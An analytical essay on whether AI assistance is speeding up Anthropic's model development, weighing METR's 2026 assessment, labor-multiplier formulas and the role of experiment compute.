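One unusually good discovery would produce a single jump, while a lasting increase in the rate of progress would put later models further and further above the old trend. The next models give limited evidence about which happened. According to its system card, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the earlier trend line, within the margin of error, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. At the old pace of 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points is about five months of progress. But Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it doesn't show how fast Anthropic's best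 models were improving. The same is true of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as not advancing the frontier.

Mythos Preview may also have had a larger training run, in which case some of the jump came from compute. A post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Kaplan's December article as saying that most of Anthropic's frontier models used no more than 10^26 operations. A reply points out that Mythos could be an exception.

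AI progress has sped up before without much help from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. That was roughly when AI companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and put more effort into reinforcement learning. A new research direction can therefore speed up progress as much as a large labor multiplier would.

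### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By the summer, Anthropic was less confident that it was below the threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company's August risk report described signs of acceleration in automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version put AI's effect on research at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

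This is hard to reconcile with the April conversion. If doubling progress took a multiplier of about 40, an estimate just below 2 would imply that productivity gains had grown nearly tenfold in four months. More likely, Anthropic had changed its conversion or started from different evidence. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

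METR reached that view during the most thorough outside study of the question so far. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, staffing and training compute. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

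Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

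METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The estimate is hard for outsiders to evaluate. METR explains in a note at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

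These results make the smallest predictions in the table harder to believe, at least for the autumn. They don't show that Greenblatt was wrong in April, because Anthropic's models improved a lot in between.

### What a steady trend can hide

A company whose models improve at a steady rate could still be getting real help from AI. By Greenblatt's formula, a labor multiplier of 1.5 makes overall progress 17 percent faster, an increase that could easily go unnoticed in a trend based on a handful of models. Also, as ideas get harder to find, keeping a steady pace requires more and more research effort, and AI labor could be supplying part of that growth.

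The same point weakens a rule in Anthropic's system card. Anthropic reasons that if its models' capabilities aren't accelerating, it can be reasonably sure that AI isn't accelerating them. This inference holds only if the pace of progress would have stayed constant without AI.

### Why observed progress fits several conversions

Nobody has measured Anthropic's labor multiplier, so we couldn't calculate the labor exponent even if we knew the company's pace of progress precisely. The table below shows the multiplier needed to explain the observed pace, assuming that algorithms account for two thirds of progress and that AI caused the stated share of the speedup.

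| Pace compared with before | AI's share of the extra speed | Multiplier needed at a = 0.55 | Multiplier needed at a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 80% | 1.7x | 3.4x |
| 2x | 44% | 2.5x | 7.6x |
| 2x | 80% | 4.2x | 23x |
| 3x | 80% | 9.3x | 134x |

With Greenblatt's exponent, METR's central estimates imply a labor multiplier of 4.2, close to the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring. This agreement is weak evidence because the survey and the assessment were about different models. The surveyed 4x also fits Anthropic's much lower exponent if the true pace of progress is near the bottom of METR's range.

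The row with 44 percent comes from Tadepalli's argument that a company buys more experiment compute for more productive researchers. If productivity and compute grow at the same rate, labor accounts for 55 percent of the combined gain and compute for 45 percent under Greenblatt's exponents. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) reports that Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80 percent, attributing 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to experiment compute, with the remaining 20 percent unexplained. The multiplier needed at a = 0.55 then falls to 2.5, which is also Kwa's central estimate.

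METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but that doesn't rule out experiment compute. Employees interviewed for the assessment described trying many more ideas at once, and one felt limited by ideas and compute but no longer by code.

Tadepalli's split depends on how easily Anthropic could get the chips. Extra experiment compute must come from new purchases or from compute used for training models and serving customers, and either source may become more expensive as the company takes more. AI would account for 80 percent of the combined gain only if experiment compute had grown less than a third as much as labor in log terms. Tadepalli calculates that this would require the cost of extra compute to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling. He finds it hard to believe that a frontier company would leave its compute so far from the best allocation for a year. But a steep rise in cost seems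 possible for a company that can't buy chips quickly.

Growth in compute and staff further complicates the comparison. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which raises research effort 1.6-fold by Greenblatt's formula. Doubling the staff, at a parallel exponent of 0.5, raises it another 1.2-fold, so effort nearly doubles in a year without any help from AI. Much of this growth only keeps pace with harder problems. Its effect on the acceleration depends on how much faster compute and staff grew after October 2025 than in METR's baseline period, and Anthropic's figures aren't public.

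The baseline also included AI help. If the multiplier was already 1.3 in March 2025, as respondents to METR's survey estimated for technical workers generally, METR's comparison measures only the increase in AI's effect since then, and the full progress multiplier would be somewhat higher.

Anthropic has begun to publish more of the missing data. In December, Kaplan released the company's curve of pretraining loss over time, after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had released OpenAI's curve for models going back to GPT-3.5. A bend in such a curve would help show whether an acceleration began before the reinforcement learning stage. But loss also falls when training runs grow, so measuring algorithmic progress from the curve also requires compute figures. Data on how companies allocate their compute, another measure Anthropic proposed in September, would help more with the dispute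 between METR and Tadepalli, if companies report experiments separately and go back far enough to cover the baseline.
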